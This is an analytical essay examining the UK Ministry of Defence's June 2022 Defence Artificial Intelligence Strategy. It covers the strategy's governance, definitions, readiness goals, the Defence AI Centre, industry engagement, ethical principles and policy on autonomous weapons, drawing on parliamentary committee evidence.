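# The UK Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022

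## Why the Ministry of Defence made AI a strategic priority

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) made artificial intelligence one of its top priorities in its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022). MOD published the policy paper on 15 June 2022 and addressed it to the whole organisation, from front-line units to personnel and logistics offices. Ben Wallace, then Defence Secretary, signed the foreword. Jeremy Quin, the minister for defence procurement, launched the paper the same day at the AI Summit in London, in a recorded message from the Falkland Islands (Wodecki, *AI Summit 2022*, 2022). MOD also informed the House of Commons in a written statement (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2022) and issued a companion policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which contains its ethical principles for AI.

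The strategy followed several government papers from 2021. The Integrated Review, which covered security, defence and foreign policy, treated excellence in AI as central to making the UK a "Science and Technology Superpower" by 2030. The Defence Command Paper applied the Review to the armed forces and warned that the speed and efficacy of AI might decide future wars. Quin repeated that warning almost word for word at the strategy's launch. The National AI Strategy covered the wider economy and promised that the public sector would set an example in using AI safely.

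Wallace opened his foreword with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had begun less than four months earlier. The invasion made the case for AI more urgent, but much of the thinking was older. MOD had set up its AI policy team in 2018, and a witness before a Commons defence sub-committee claimed to recognise "whole paragraphs that are lifted from what we wrote in 2018".

### Who runs what in the ministry

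MOD uses what it calls a delegated model. Its Head Office sets AI policy, defines the military capabilities it wants and directs a few strategic programmes. Other organisations with their own budgets handle most of the delivery, chiefly the Front Line Commands. In 2022 these were the Navy, Army, Air Force and Strategic Command, which ran joint forces and the ministry's digital services. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) does research, and Defence Equipment and Support buys and maintains equipment.

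The Ministry of Defence wrote that "there is no single overall owner for AI in Defence." Two bodies share responsibility for keeping the work consistent. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU), a policy team dating from 2018, writes the rules for developing and using AI, while the new Defence AI Centre (DAIC) coordinates research and handles technical matters. The Second Permanent Secretary, a civil servant, and the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff, a military officer, oversee the strategy as a whole.

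### What MOD means by AI, and what it wants from it

MOD defines AI as "a family of general-purpose technologies", any of which may let machines do work that normally takes human or biological intelligence, especially when the machines learn from data how to do it. Most of this definition comes from the National AI Strategy, but MOD added the phrase about general-purpose technologies, which makes the first step of its argument part of the definition.

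The definition is also very wide. It covers machine learning, in which software finds patterns in sample data and applies them to new data, as well as the much older techniques of rule engines and symbolic logic. This breadth later made the military's use of AI hard to measure. When a parliamentarian asked in 2024 what proportion of military capabilities incorporated AI, the Ministry of Defence (2024) replied that it could not give accurate statistics because some of the technologies had been in widespread use for decades.

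The definition comes with a five-level scale of autonomy. At the first level, a human operates the system. At the second, the system assists its operator. At the third, "task autonomy", the system carries out pre-set tasks on its own once the operator has started them. At the fourth, "conditional autonomy", the operator chooses an action and the system performs it under supervision, in specified conditions. At the fifth, a "highly autonomous" system makes independent decisions within goals that humans have defined. MOD sets no maximum level of autonomy. It says the right degree of human oversight depends on the system's design, its mission and the circumstances.

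The scale does not fit the definition well. In MOD's diagram, narrow AI begins at task autonomy, which would seem to exclude software that only helps a person to plan or to read an image. Several of the examples the strategy showcases are software of this kind.

The vision comes in one sentence: in AI, MOD is to be the "most effective, efficient, trusted and influential" defence ministry anywhere "for our size". The strategy glosses each adjective (trust, for instance, means trust by the public, partners and staff) but attaches no measure to any of them, and it names no comparable ministries. "For our size" makes the ambition more modest and also harder to check. Four objectives follow:

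1. Turn MOD into an "AI ready" organisation, with the skills, data, computing power and policies to use AI widely.
2. Adopt and exploit AI "at pace and scale" for military advantage.
3. Strengthen the British companies and universities that can supply defence and security AI.
4. Shape the development of AI worldwide to promote security, stability and democratic values.

### The argument and its evidence

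In the strategy's introduction, MOD implicitly argues that it must adopt AI quickly and widely. Its reasoning is that AI is a general-purpose technology, so it affects everything defence does. Adversaries are investing heavily in AI and may accept risks that the UK would refuse. AI also shortens the time available for decisions, and those who do not adopt it fall behind.

The claim about breadth has the best support. The strategy describes software that picks out objects in satellite images and autonomous boats that hunt sea mines. It also reports "over 200" AI-related research and development programmes, on subjects from swarming drones to talent management.

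The figure of 200 programmes is a rough estimate. In August 2022 an applicant requested their titles under the Freedom of Information Act. The Ministry of Defence (2023) replied that a data-collection exercise in 2019 had found about 140 activities. Some had since ended, others had begun, the original list had left out certain back-office projects, and officials had judged from their general understanding that the total was at least 200. MOD kept no central list. The 70 or so titles it released cover a wide range of work, including predictive maintenance for the CH47 helicopter, a virtual agent for personnel administration and a very large uncrewed submarine. They also include the MOD Digital Academy and an entry headed "Antibiotics, Antibodies & Autophagy". The figure is decent evidence that people all over the ministry were trying AI, but it doesn't show how many of the projects worked.

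MOD gives examples of adversaries' capabilities but hardly any figures. It describes Russia's S-70 Okhotnik, a 25-ton jet drone that Russia says has some level of artificial intelligence. It also cites a 2017 attack in which Houthi forces in Yemen badly damaged a Saudi frigate with an uncrewed boat full of explosives, but concedes that such weapons may only follow GPS waypoints. The attack illustrates the danger of cheap uncrewed weapons, to which AI might one day be added.

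The endnotes, which appear only in the PDF version, show that the sourcing here is thin. The Ministry of Defence cites Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, on Russian priorities and a tracker of AI talent on China's progress. The only foreign governments whose spending the strategy quantifies are allies: $800m for AI and $1.7bn for autonomy in the US defence budget request for 2021, a German plan worth €3bn over seven years, and a French plan worth €1.5bn. *UK Parliament Defence Committee says country's use of AI in defence underdeveloped* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2025) reports that the Commons Defence Committee later put Chinese and American government spending on AI at four times the British level each.

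MOD also claims that adversaries will probably use AI in ways the UK would find unacceptable on legal, ethical or safety grounds. It infers this from their "appetite for risk" and cites no source. The inference is plausible, and the best evidence may well be secret, but an outside reader has to take it on trust.

The strategy's main example of AI's effect on decision times is Exercise Spring Storm, a NATO exercise in Estonia. In May 2021, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried a machine-learning engine that processed data about terrain and surroundings to help them plan. MOD calls this the first use of AI on a British Army operation, referring to the Army's standing deployment in Estonia. It reports "a significant reduction in planning time" compared with the human team, and results of equal or higher quality.

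MOD does not say how large the reduction was. Neither Pathfinder International's *Artificial Intelligence Used On Army Operation For The First Time*, which carries the 2021 announcement, nor Forces News' *British Army Uses Artificial Intelligence On Operation For First Time* gives any figures. Both quote a user, Major James McEvoy, who said the kit had outperformed expectations. Janes, the defence-intelligence company that supplied some of the data, adds that it had worked with the Army on the project for two years. To assess the result, one would want to know how long the staff and the engine each took, how many plans the Army compared, and who judged their quality. Without those details, Spring Storm shows only that soldiers could use such a tool in the field and that at least one user was satisfied with it.

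Even a carefully measured trial would have supported only the claim that AI makes planning staff faster, which is useful whatever the enemy does. MOD's other claim, that enemy AI will force British commanders to respond at machine speed, is a forecast. The strategy says new technologies are "likely to compress decision times dramatically". It also treats speed as a danger, listing "machine-speed escalation" among the ways AI could upset nuclear deterrence.

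MOD's case for urgency depends on its claim that "those who adopt and adapt successfully will prosper; the unsuccessful will fall behind". It gives no figures or historical cases to support this, and the claim is close to a tautology because it compares success with failure. Comparing early adopters with late ones would be more useful. A late adopter might do tolerably well by letting others make the mistakes and then buying what works. MOD plans to do some of this itself by prioritising techniques that private companies have already proved. It also admits "significant uncertainty" about how useful many AI technologies will be and when they will mature.

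Events since 2022 support this claim better than the strategy's own evidence did. In January 2025 the Defence Committee concluded from the war in Ukraine that AI was already delivering military advantage, according to Wired-Gov's *Defence Committee* (2025). The head of the armed forces said in the *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week* (2026) that AI had at least as much transformative potential as the internet and cloud computing.

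These arguments only partly support rapid adoption across MOD. If AI is useful almost everywhere, that is a reason to adopt it widely. Hostile investment and shrinking decision times are reasons to adopt it fast, but mainly in fighting, intelligence and cyber defence. MOD is not competing with adversaries in back-office work such as payroll. There, the strategy relies on the argument that automation raises productivity, which would justify adopting AI at whatever speed saves money. Combining the two arguments makes the case for speed look more general than it is. The strategy does limit rapid and systematic adoption to cases "where it is the right solution", but this qualification is easy to miss among its more emphatic passages.

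### Irresistible adoption and the "race to the bottom"

In the introduction, MOD acknowledges that AI raises fundamental questions about human agency, rights and accountability, but says that "the widespread use and adoption of these technologies is irresistible". Four chapters later it insists that there must be no "race to the bottom", by which it means pursuing capability without regard for responsibilities and safeguards.

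The two statements can both be true. MOD seems to think that nobody can choose whether AI spreads but that governments can choose how they use it, and it says elsewhere that the technology's forms, uses and impacts "are not pre-determined". But if, as the rest of its argument holds, speed wins wars and adversaries will skip safeguards that take time, then every state that keeps its safeguards has a reason to loosen them, which can start a race to the bottom.

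MOD's main reply is that responsibility makes adoption faster. On launch day, Laurence Lee, then Second Permanent Secretary, explained in *Artificial Intelligence for Our Defence and Security* (Lee, 2022) that MOD depends on private companies and academics for AI, and that its efforts will fail if they do not want to work with it. That is a sensible point about recruiting partners, but it is less helpful to a commander who must decide whether to field a system before testing is finished. The strategy describes testing as a significant risk to its objectives, calls for some algorithms to be ready within hours, and predicts that some military AI will malfunction, especially if states compromise on safety in the rush to deploy.

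MOD promises to comply with international law and to keep human political control of nuclear weapons. It leaves open whether it would adopt a safeguard that the law does not require if doing so would lose the UK a real advantage. Wallace's foreword does little to resolve this. He asks readers to count the AI-enabled devices in their homes and consider whether the country shouldn't defend itself with the same technology, but an error in a weapon can do more harm than an error in a household device.

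### Money

The strategy had no budget of its own. It gives American, German and French sums but no British total, and the statement in Hansard gives no sum at all. MOD's launch announcement, as published in Pathfinder International's *Future Of UK Defence Artificial Intelligence Launched*, includes one specific AI contract: £7m from Dstl to the Northern Irish software company Kainos for AI experimentation that would support up to 20 data-science jobs.

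The larger funding figures around the strategy's launch came from earlier decisions. The government had already promised defence an extra £24bn over four years, and MOD intended to spend £6.6bn on research and development in the same period. That budget covered AI as well as cyber, space, directed-energy weapons and other areas. It also funded a £2bn science and technology portfolio to 2026, which included expanded AI research, according to techUK's *Ministry of Defence publishes new Science & Technology portfolio*. techUK's *Ministry of Defence publishes Artificial Intelligence Strategy* welcomed the strategy together with a £1.1bn increase for defence research in general.

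MOD could not say afterwards how much of this it had spent on AI. In February 2024, James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, was asked for annual AI spending since 2016. He answered in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the DAIC was monitoring over 250 projects, but that the total spending was difficult to calculate because AI costs were usually included in those of larger programmes. Separate budget holders are responsible for most of the ministry's delivery, so Head Office could declare AI a priority, but the commands would have to find much of the money by spending less on something else.

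## Preparing the ministry and adopting AI: the first two objectives and the Defence AI Centre

Because separate budget holders do most of the delivery, Head Office could not make MOD "AI ready" by decree. It asked every organisation in defence to judge its own readiness against five questions. They appear in the Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), the report of an inquiry that a sub-committee had begun before the 2024 election. In paraphrase:

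1. Have you assessed how AI will change your work, and identified where it is the right solution?
2. Do you have the culture, leadership, policies and skills to act quickly on what AI produces?
3. Do you have accessible, structured, usable data, and do you keep collecting it?
4. Do you have suitable computing power that can grow with demand, in the cloud or at the "edge" (on or near equipment in the field)?
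5. Do you have models that are fit for purpose, and can you build, test, deploy and update them fast enough?

The questions cover sensible topics but have no pass mark. Each organisation decides for itself what counts as suitable or fast enough, so two units in the same condition could honestly give different answers.

MOD later worked towards a common definition of AI readiness. In 2023 a new Defence Command Paper promised "ambitious targets" for readiness by 2025. Paul Lincoln, then Second Permanent Secretary, explained the working definition in the Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024) of 19 March. Officials took readiness to be the "tipping point" at which people, processes, technology and data are mature enough for AI to spread from specialists to everyone else. One might recognise that point once it was reached, but Lincoln attached no numbers to it.

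### Skills

The MOD addressed skills first, warning of "a severe skills deficit" if it did not act quickly. It promised a Defence AI Skills Framework listing the skills each part of defence needed. A Head of AI Profession, based in the DAIC, would own the framework and design career paths. The MOD also promised to develop options for an AI pay premium, recruit more specialist reservists, and require all senior leaders to understand the basics of AI. Where appropriate, military operators of AI would need licences and regular re-certification, much as vehicle drivers do.

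The framework was needed early because it is hard to recruit or pay people for jobs that nobody has defined. But MOD was still developing it in December 2024, two and a half years after the strategy. In June 2024, MOD had appointed a Capability Lead for AI Talent and Skills, which looks like the promised Head of AI Profession under another title. The Defence Committee found very little information on what AI skills MOD thought it needed.

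There was more progress on pay. Lincoln told the sub-committee that a new framework for data, digital and technology staff offered the median private-sector rate, an increase of up to £18,000 a year in three civil service grades. The framework covers digital staff in general, and the median may not attract a good machine-learning engineer. A few weeks earlier, at the hearing recorded in the Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024) of 27 February, the MP Richard Drax said a recent advertisement for deputy head of the DAIC had offered about £60,000. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy who advised the inquiry, had called that uncompetitive.

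Leaders received little training. By March 2024, about 40 senior leaders had joined a digital learning programme, which had held six sessions, one of them on AI. When MPs asked whether defence had the resources and skills to keep up, Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy commander of Strategic Command, said, "The easy answer is no," and added that the whole country was short of them.

### Data and computing power

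MOD ranked data second in importance only to its people, but admitted that its own data was "too often stove-piped, badly curated, undervalued and even discarded". To fix this, it wanted each part of defence to maintain a data strategy, adopt standard formats and share registers of the data it held. It also wanted to buy software that records how people use it, producing new data as a by-product.

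Training data must be carefully selected and labelled, as well as plentiful. Neil Morphett, a chief engineer at Lockheed Martin UK, gave the Defence Sub-Committee the example of a system trained on photographs of tanks that all point right, because that is how the Army parks them. The system may learn to identify tanks by the direction they point, and nobody will notice until later. People who label sensitive material need security clearance, and contractors and allies hold much of the useful data. MOD planned to explore synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, but these help only if the imitation is good. In 2025 the Defence Committee found that many of the problems MOD had diagnosed in its 2021 data strategy persisted.

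The promises on computing power were more specific, so they make a good test of the readiness questions. Cloud hosting lets users share computers and use more capacity as they need it. In June 2022 MOD already had cloud hosting for Official Sensitive data. It promised a cloud for Secret data by the end of 2022 and one for Above Secret data by the end of 2024.

If MOD had kept its promise, a team analysing Secret intelligence could have answered yes to the fourth question in January 2023. According to the Defence Committee, MOD missed the Secret target, and the data-analysis company Palantir gave the new date as the end of 2024. Lincoln, however, said that a "Secret on-premises cloud" had been running since early 2023, but didn't explain what it offered AI developers. The team would have waited months if that service had enough capacity for its models, but perhaps two years or more if it needed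 the much larger "hyperscale" cloud that MOD had promised in its 2021 digital strategy.

Either way, the team could have done little about it, because the MOD's chief information officer was responsible for common infrastructure. A personnel office that used only Official Sensitive data could have answered yes throughout. The question is a reasonable way to find gaps, but it works poorly for holding a unit to account.

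It is less clear what happened to the Above Secret cloud. The Committee agreed its report on 17 December 2024, two weeks before the cloud's deadline, and recorded no outcome.

Lincoln also told the Defence Sub-Committee that MOD had met 93% of the previous year's milestones under its digital strategy. Such a percentage can count a delayed cloud system the same as a delayed document. In 2023 the Commons Public Accounts Committee had found MOD struggling with its largest digital programmes, the ones AI most depends on.

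### Testing, and whether MOD was ready

AI is harder to test than most military equipment because engineers often cannot explain why a system reached a decision, and because some systems keep learning after they enter service. MOD chose to apply a principle it already used for safety-critical equipment, that risk should be "As Low as Reasonably Practical". Several bodies, including the DAIC and the Defence Safety Authority, were to write a testing and certification framework that covered both systems and their operators.

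MOD published its main policy on the subject, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence* (JSP 936), in November 2024, well over two years after the strategy. Each organisation within the ministry then nominated a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). The Defence Committee thought the policy was detailed on managing risk but noted that it contained little about pace, which matters because the ministry wanted some algorithms ready within hours.

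MOD had also said it would explore requiring equipment programmes to be "AI ready". By March 2024 it had settled on a milder approach, with the boards that approve programmes asking those in charge to explain why a capability is not AI-ready. Morphett had warned the month before that a search for "AI" in a current major tender might find nothing, although some of these systems will serve for 20 to 40 years. Asking at the approval stage should catch new programmes that are not AI-ready, but it does less for equipment that has already been approved.

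James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, told MPs that MOD was not yet at the highest level of readiness in every respect and that he would like to go "a lot further". Morphett's answer on whether MOD was ready was "probably no". Simon Harwood, chief technology officer of the defence company Leonardo UK, compared MOD to a good amateur marathon runner, not one of the professionals at the front.

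The Committee concluded that readiness was the wrong target because its meaning changes with the technology. It proposed that MOD should instead aim to become "AI-native", an organisation that instinctively uses AI to solve problems. The objection to a fixed target is reasonable, but instinct is even harder to measure than readiness, and the Committee itself complained that MOD had no clear way of measuring its progress. Lincoln's tipping point, if defined with figures, would be more useful for checking progress.

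### AI Now, AI Next and human-machine teaming

For the second objective, adopting AI "at pace and scale", the MOD divided the work by the maturity of the technology. AI Now covers mature techniques that need little or no adaptation for military use, such as software for managing finances, scheduling maintenance or combining intelligence from several sources. Local teams choose these products and buy or build them, while the DAIC keeps the overall programme coherent. AI Next covers research that might give a decisive edge in combat. Because its technical and policy risks are higher, the MOD expected to lead it centrally, at first through its science and technology programme.

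This is sensible, because a logistics office knows its own spare-parts problem better than Head Office does, and few local budget holders would pay for research that may produce nothing. Cartlidge told the Defence Sub-Committee about one local success at the Yeovilton naval air base, where AI was helping to maintain Wildcat helicopters so that more of them were available to fly.

In both categories MOD's default is human-machine teaming, in which machines provide fast analysis while people exercise judgement and take responsibility. MOD gives legal and ethical reasons for this, and a practical one: the combination should outperform either alone. It also says it will not assume that AI reduces the number of staff it needs.

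MOD's description of human-machine teaming covers very different arrangements. In Project SPOTTER, software watches locations in classified satellite images around the clock and flags changes, which helps human analysts decide where to spend their time. In Project Wilton, a single controller sets the overall objective for three mine-hunting boats, which then revise the plan and reassign tasks among themselves during the mission. The analyst examines the evidence case by case while the controller mostly supervises, so an outsider who knows only that a system uses human-machine teaming can tell little about how much the human decides.

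The division between Now and Next soon became outdated. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the strategy. Faculty AI, a British company, told the inquiry that progress in large language models had already made some of the strategy's key assumptions obsolete. Palantir wrote that other armed forces and private companies were already using several capabilities that MOD had classed as AI Next. It added that, within 18 months of the strategy's publication, the war in Ukraine had proved the value of AI in operational planning, which MOD had placed even further in the future.

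Both companies sell AI for defence and work with MOD, so they had an interest in persuading it to buy more, and sooner. Lockheed Martin and Leonardo are suppliers too, but their witnesses were less dismissive. Morphett thought the strategy did "a good job, as it stands", and Harwood pointed out that language models differ from the sensor-data fusion his company works on. The point about Ukraine has support beyond the companies' word, since the Defence Committee cited outside research and reporting on Ukraine's use of AI to analyse battlefield data and to guide drones when jamming cuts the link to their pilots. The committee agreed that parts of the strategy were out of date.

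The distinction still has some use, since some technologies will always be more mature than others. But MOD gave the two categories different owners, which causes a problem when a technique moves from Next to Now in a year. Responsibility then has to move from central researchers to local teams, who must notice the change and find the money. MOD planned to refresh the strategy after two years, which is slow by comparison. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, doubted that any refresh could keep up.

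The handover from trial to service was also slow. Morphett estimated that an idea takes about two years to reach users through an existing programme and five if MOD has to set up a new one. Nearly two years into a strategy that aimed for scale, he said that finding AI staff was not yet a massive problem for his company, a large supplier, because MOD had no huge programmes that demanded AI. The Committee also found MOD good at experiments and prototypes but poor at turning them into equipment in general use.

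### The Defence AI Centre

The DAIC, which was supposed to help with this, was older than the strategy. Boris Johnson announced it as Prime Minister in November 2020, and the Ministry of Defence records that it reached "initial operating capability", the point at which a new body can begin limited work, in April 2022. Yet the strategy, published that June, lists delivering the DAIC at that same stage among four immediate priorities in its closing chapter. Perhaps the ministry wrote the list earlier and forgot to update it.

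The strategy defined three functions for the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre (DAIC). It was to champion AI across defence, enable and coordinate the rapid development and scaling of important projects, and give the rest of defence access to shared data services and expertise, so that each armed service did not have to build its own. The DAIC calls itself a "federated organisation". It draws its core team from Defence Digital (the part of Strategic Command that runs shared IT), Dstl and the Future Capability Group at Defence Equipment and Support.

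On paper, the DAU's policy work, which includes ethics and the level of risk MOD will accept, is distinct enough from the DAIC's technical work, but people close to the work confused the two bodies. Morphett thought the DAU owned the DAIC. Lincoln, to whom the DAU reported, told MPs that the DAU was responsible for "championing" AI, which is the DAIC's first function, though this may have been a slip of the tongue.

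MPs pressed harder on the DAIC's authority. Mark Francois argued that changing anything in such a bureaucratic ministry takes strong backing from ministers or a four-star officer, then established that a one-star officer, a Navy commodore, ran the DAIC. The trade body techUK did not know whether the DAIC could impose an approach on the services, which have their own AI centres. Harwood noted that the DAIC's experimental arm, DAIC-X, brought together Strategic Command, Dstl and the Future Capability Group, and asked where the other commands were. His question matters because, as the research institute RAND Europe told the inquiry, technical knowledge is concentrated in Dstl and the DAIC, while officials in the Front Line Commands decide what to buy.

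Francois also asked Morphett where the DAIC was. "If it has a physical presence somewhere, I do not know where it is," Morphett replied, though he added that Lockheed Martin's own AI centre was also dispersed. A dispersed team suits a body that exists to connect others, but it is less convenient for a small company looking for a place to make contact. The Defence Committee recommended that the DAIC should have its own premises.

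One possible remedy for weak authority is a single powerful chief for AI, and the consultancies KBR and Frazer-Nash proposed a senior named official. Stringer disagreed, saying that an official responsible only for AI would produce "a lot of conferences" without getting anything to work. Harwood's evidence gives this some support, since he told MPs that nobody buys AI itself, only systems that contain it. An AI chief would have little authority without control of those systems, but controlling them would mean running most of the ministry's equipment programme.

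Copinger-Symes described the trade-off as between "moving quickly on your own and going a long way together". Units that buy their own cloud and tools get what they need sooner, but defence pays for the same things many times and ends up with systems that cannot exchange data.

The Committee sided with Stringer. It wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff to lead the transformation of the armed forces, including AI, while Strategic Command kept the services' systems compatible and the DAIC spread knowledge. This would give AI a senior enough leader. But Francois had doubted whether Lieutenant General Rob Magowan, who oversaw military capability, had time to drive AI on top of his other duties, and the Chief of the Defence Staff is about as busy. Harwood suggested looking at an older arrangement, in which MOD had 11 directors of equipment capability, two of whom worked across all the services.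 That would give someone both the time and the remit, but it would also take some power back from the commands.

The DAIC's most visible work has been in publications, events and trials. In February 2024 it published the *Defence AI Playbook*, which the strategy had promised and which uses case studies to illustrate six kinds of problem that AI might help to solve. The Defence Committee judged it too short on detail to guide investors. The DAIC's head led the UK's AI work under AUKUS, the partnership with Australia and the United States. AUKUS trials included a 2024 exercise in which the three countries' drones worked together to find targets. The DAIC also lists a robot dog hackathon and several industry events. These activities fit its role of championing AI, but they are weaker evidence that it has provided the shared services that were meant to save each command from building its own.

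The UK Defence Journal's *Balancing public and private sector roles in defence AI* (January 2025) reported a ministerial answer to Parliament that still named the DAIC as one of two key bodies for defence AI, alongside the procurement team Commercial X.

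## Working with industry and setting rules for military AI: the third and fourth objectives

The third objective is the Ministry of Defence's plan for getting Britain's AI companies and universities to work on defence. The ministry needed them because most new AI comes from outside government, and in the strategy it called them a national resource "as vital now as coal and steel were in the industrial age". The DAIC was also responsible for bringing companies into the ministry's work, through an engagement team that would include people on loan from the private sector.

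### What MOD offered suppliers

The plan roughly follows the steps a new supplier would go through with MOD. MOD first says what it needs, through a new Defence and National Security AI Network, so that companies can judge whether there is a market. It then makes buying quicker, especially for small digital purchases and for moving from a successful trial to an order. Once a company is interested, MOD gives it access to data, specialist computers and test facilities that it could not easily find elsewhere. Finally, MOD helps small firms grow through mentoring, introductions to investors and sometimes a government stake.

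The Defence Committee found that the first step, on which the later ones depend, had failed. MOD had not told industry clearly enough what kind of AI it wanted to buy, or how a small company could sell to it. In written evidence to the inquiry, Keith Dear said that this rewarded "PowerPoint deep" pitches while suppliers waited for funded contracts with specifications they could meet.

Research for the government in 2023 counted 3,713 AI companies in the UK, but nobody knows how many of them work on defence. KBR and Frazer-Nash valued the UK's military AI sector at about £285m in 2023 and projected £1.2bn by 2028, which would require growth of about a third a year. Simona Soare, a professor at Lancaster University, thought the UK did well by European standards and cited an estimate that it invests twice as much in defence AI as France and Germany. But MOD had no formal way of comparing the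 British sector with others, so it could not have shown that the third objective was strengthening the sector.

Soare also told MPs that 75–80% of the companies were small enterprises or start-ups, and that fewer than one in five start-ups lasted four years. She saw no separate defence AI sector in the UK, so the figures probably describe AI companies in general, and MOD can hardly be blamed for most of the failures. But Morphett had estimated that an idea takes two to five years to reach users through MOD, so many start-ups will have closed before the ministry places a sizeable order.

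Security rules add to the delay. A company may need cleared staff and an approved computer system before it can see the data it needs to build something worth buying, and without a contract it may not be able to afford the wait. Andrew van der Lem, head of defence at Faculty AI, told MPs that a non-traditional supplier cannot provide a solution if clearance is slow. His company had recently seen clearances for individuals speed up, but it still described the certification of small firms' IT as "a key blocker" to using even moderately sensitive data.

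MOD changed some of its buying habits. Palantir and Faculty AI praised its Commercial X team, and in February 2024 MOD told officials, under a new procurement model, to field a basic version of a system early and improve it in service. But the committee heard that very few small companies with grants from the Defence and Security Accelerator, MOD's innovation fund, had gone on to sell at scale. It recommended setting aside part of the existing procurement budget to turn successful prototypes into equipment. This seems the most useful of its proposals, because it deals with the point when a small company is most likely to run out of money.

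MOD will also have less power over these suppliers than it is used to. James Black of RAND Europe pointed out that MOD has leverage over the big defence contractors because it is their main customer. A company with plenty of civilian clients can turn down MOD's business.

Under the fourth objective, MOD limited this openness by promising to protect sensitive technology with export controls, checks on foreign researchers and powers to intervene in foreign investment. It expected most AI Now products to be suitable for global competition, but thought AI Next might need suppliers based in Britain. These measures could help a start-up by making it more valuable to MOD, or hurt it by deterring foreign investors it needs to survive.

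### Why ethics comes into it

MOD believed that academics and companies "demand confidence that they are working with a responsible actor", so the strategy's chapter on industry makes several ethical promises. MOD would be open about how it uses AI, tell partners early on how and why it would use their algorithms, and publish as much as possible about its safeguards. It would also ensure that individual developers could raise concerns and ask for more information. This could matter to an engineer who writes object-recognition software without knowing whether it will be used in a mine-hunter or a missile.

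The strategy gives no survey or other evidence that ethical doubts keep people away from defence work. Toby Breckon, a professor of computer vision at Durham University, told the Defence Committee that few computer science graduates enter the defence sector, but he attributed this to pay, flexibility and the freedom to publish. A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, however, found that both ethical concerns and pay were barriers to recruitment. The Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) reprints that finding, but its reply is almost entirely about pay and careers.

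In return, MOD expected suppliers to disclose the limitations of their systems and their own uncertainties, and to remain accountable for a system throughout its life. It also wanted them to "actively pursue and engage with cutting-edge research on technical AI safety", including interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its results) and formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification). These were principles for future codes of conduct, which MOD planned to develop with industry and academics, and they were not contractually binding.

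Three years later, the Ministry of Defence's senior officers for responsible AI were still asking for more consistent contract terms. Their report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), describes some suppliers as exceptionally conscientious and suggests using questionnaires and model cards, which are short descriptions of what a model does and where it fails. It does not mention suppliers' engagement with safety research.

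### The five principles and the ethics panel

MOD set out its own obligations in the companion policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). It wrote the principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, after consulting more than 100 experts over 18 months. They apply to every use of AI, from the back office to the battlefield:

1. Human-centricity. Teams must assess a system's good and bad effects on everyone it touches, including the targets of military action.
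2. Responsibility. Humans must answer for a system at every stage of its life, and nobody may deploy it without clear lines of accountability.
3. Understanding. People who work with a system must know enough about it for their role, which may include knowing when not to use it. If a model is too opaque to explain fully, MOD must be able to audit either the system or its outputs.
4. Bias and harm mitigation. Those responsible must look for unintended bias and harm and reduce them, and keep doing so as the system learns or moves to a new setting.
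5. Reliability. A system must perform as intended within acceptable limits, withstand attack and undergo regular testing.

The principles rely heavily on words such as "appropriate" and "suitably". Rules that cover both payroll software and missiles have to be somewhat vague, but this vagueness leaves most of the hard decisions to whoever applies them.

MOD also declined to rule out ideas at the concept stage. It compared AI to electricity, arguing that planners of a major system deal with electrical hazards during design, manufacture and use rather than first debating whether electricity will make the system unsafe. The comparison works well for software that schedules repairs but is less convincing for weapons, because AI, unlike electricity, can select targets.

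An AI Ethics Advisory Panel had advised on the principles. Its 15 members in 2022 included specialists in ethics and law, a BAE Systems engineer and Richard Moyes, the director of the campaign group Article 36. Five members, including the chair, Laurence Lee, were MOD officials or officers. The panel could not make decisions, and it had played no part in MOD's policies on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety.

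### Weapons that select and attack targets

The MOD says that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. It opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be live supervision or setting the system's operating limits beforehand, so a person does not have to approve every shot.

MOD gives the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire on hypersonic weapons faster than a human could react. Few people would want a sailor to approve each interception. Setting limits in advance is a weaker safeguard in a town, where civilians move about and conditions may change after launch. MOD acknowledged in 2024 that a high-speed air defence system might warrant more autonomy than a weapon in a complex urban environment, but it set no minimum level of human involvement for either.

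### Shaping the rules abroad

The fourth objective applies this approach to diplomacy. MOD regards international humanitarian law as the best way to regulate military AI. The law's core principles require forces to distinguish combatants from civilians, use only the force they need, avoid needless suffering, and keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain. Because the law deals with a technology's effects, governments do not have to rewrite it for each new one.

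The UK also reviews the legality of every new weapon, as Article 36 of a protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. AI complicates this because a weapon that keeps learning may change after lawyers have reviewed it. The Lords committee asked for thresholds that would trigger a new review. MOD replied that one would be appropriate if an update materially changed the weapon. That is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much change is material.

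The main forum for negotiation is a group of government experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2022 the UK wanted this group to agree on good practice and positive obligations. In March 2023 the UK co-sponsored draft articles on preventing autonomous weapons that by their nature cannot comply with humanitarian law, and that May it joined 51 other states in a similar statement. The UK says the law already prohibits such weapons, so the proposals would clarify existing duties without banning anything new.

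The UK later joined the consensus on a stronger mandate for the group to draft elements of an instrument by 2025 "without prejudging its nature". That wording allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to keep talking. In October 2025 MOD said its aim at the UN was to advance norms on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, much the same position as in 2022. It did not say whether the UK would accept a binding treaty.

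MOD's plans for limiting the spread of military AI concentrated on components, hardware and data, which was realistic given that it expected many forms of AI to be everywhere and easy to obtain. It was particularly concerned about states that pass technology to armed groups. To reduce the risk of accidental clashes, it proposed codes of conduct and exchanges of good practice on testing, and said it was critical to talk to potential adversaries as well as allies. It also noted that commanders in a crisis may need to know whether the system in front of them uses AI.

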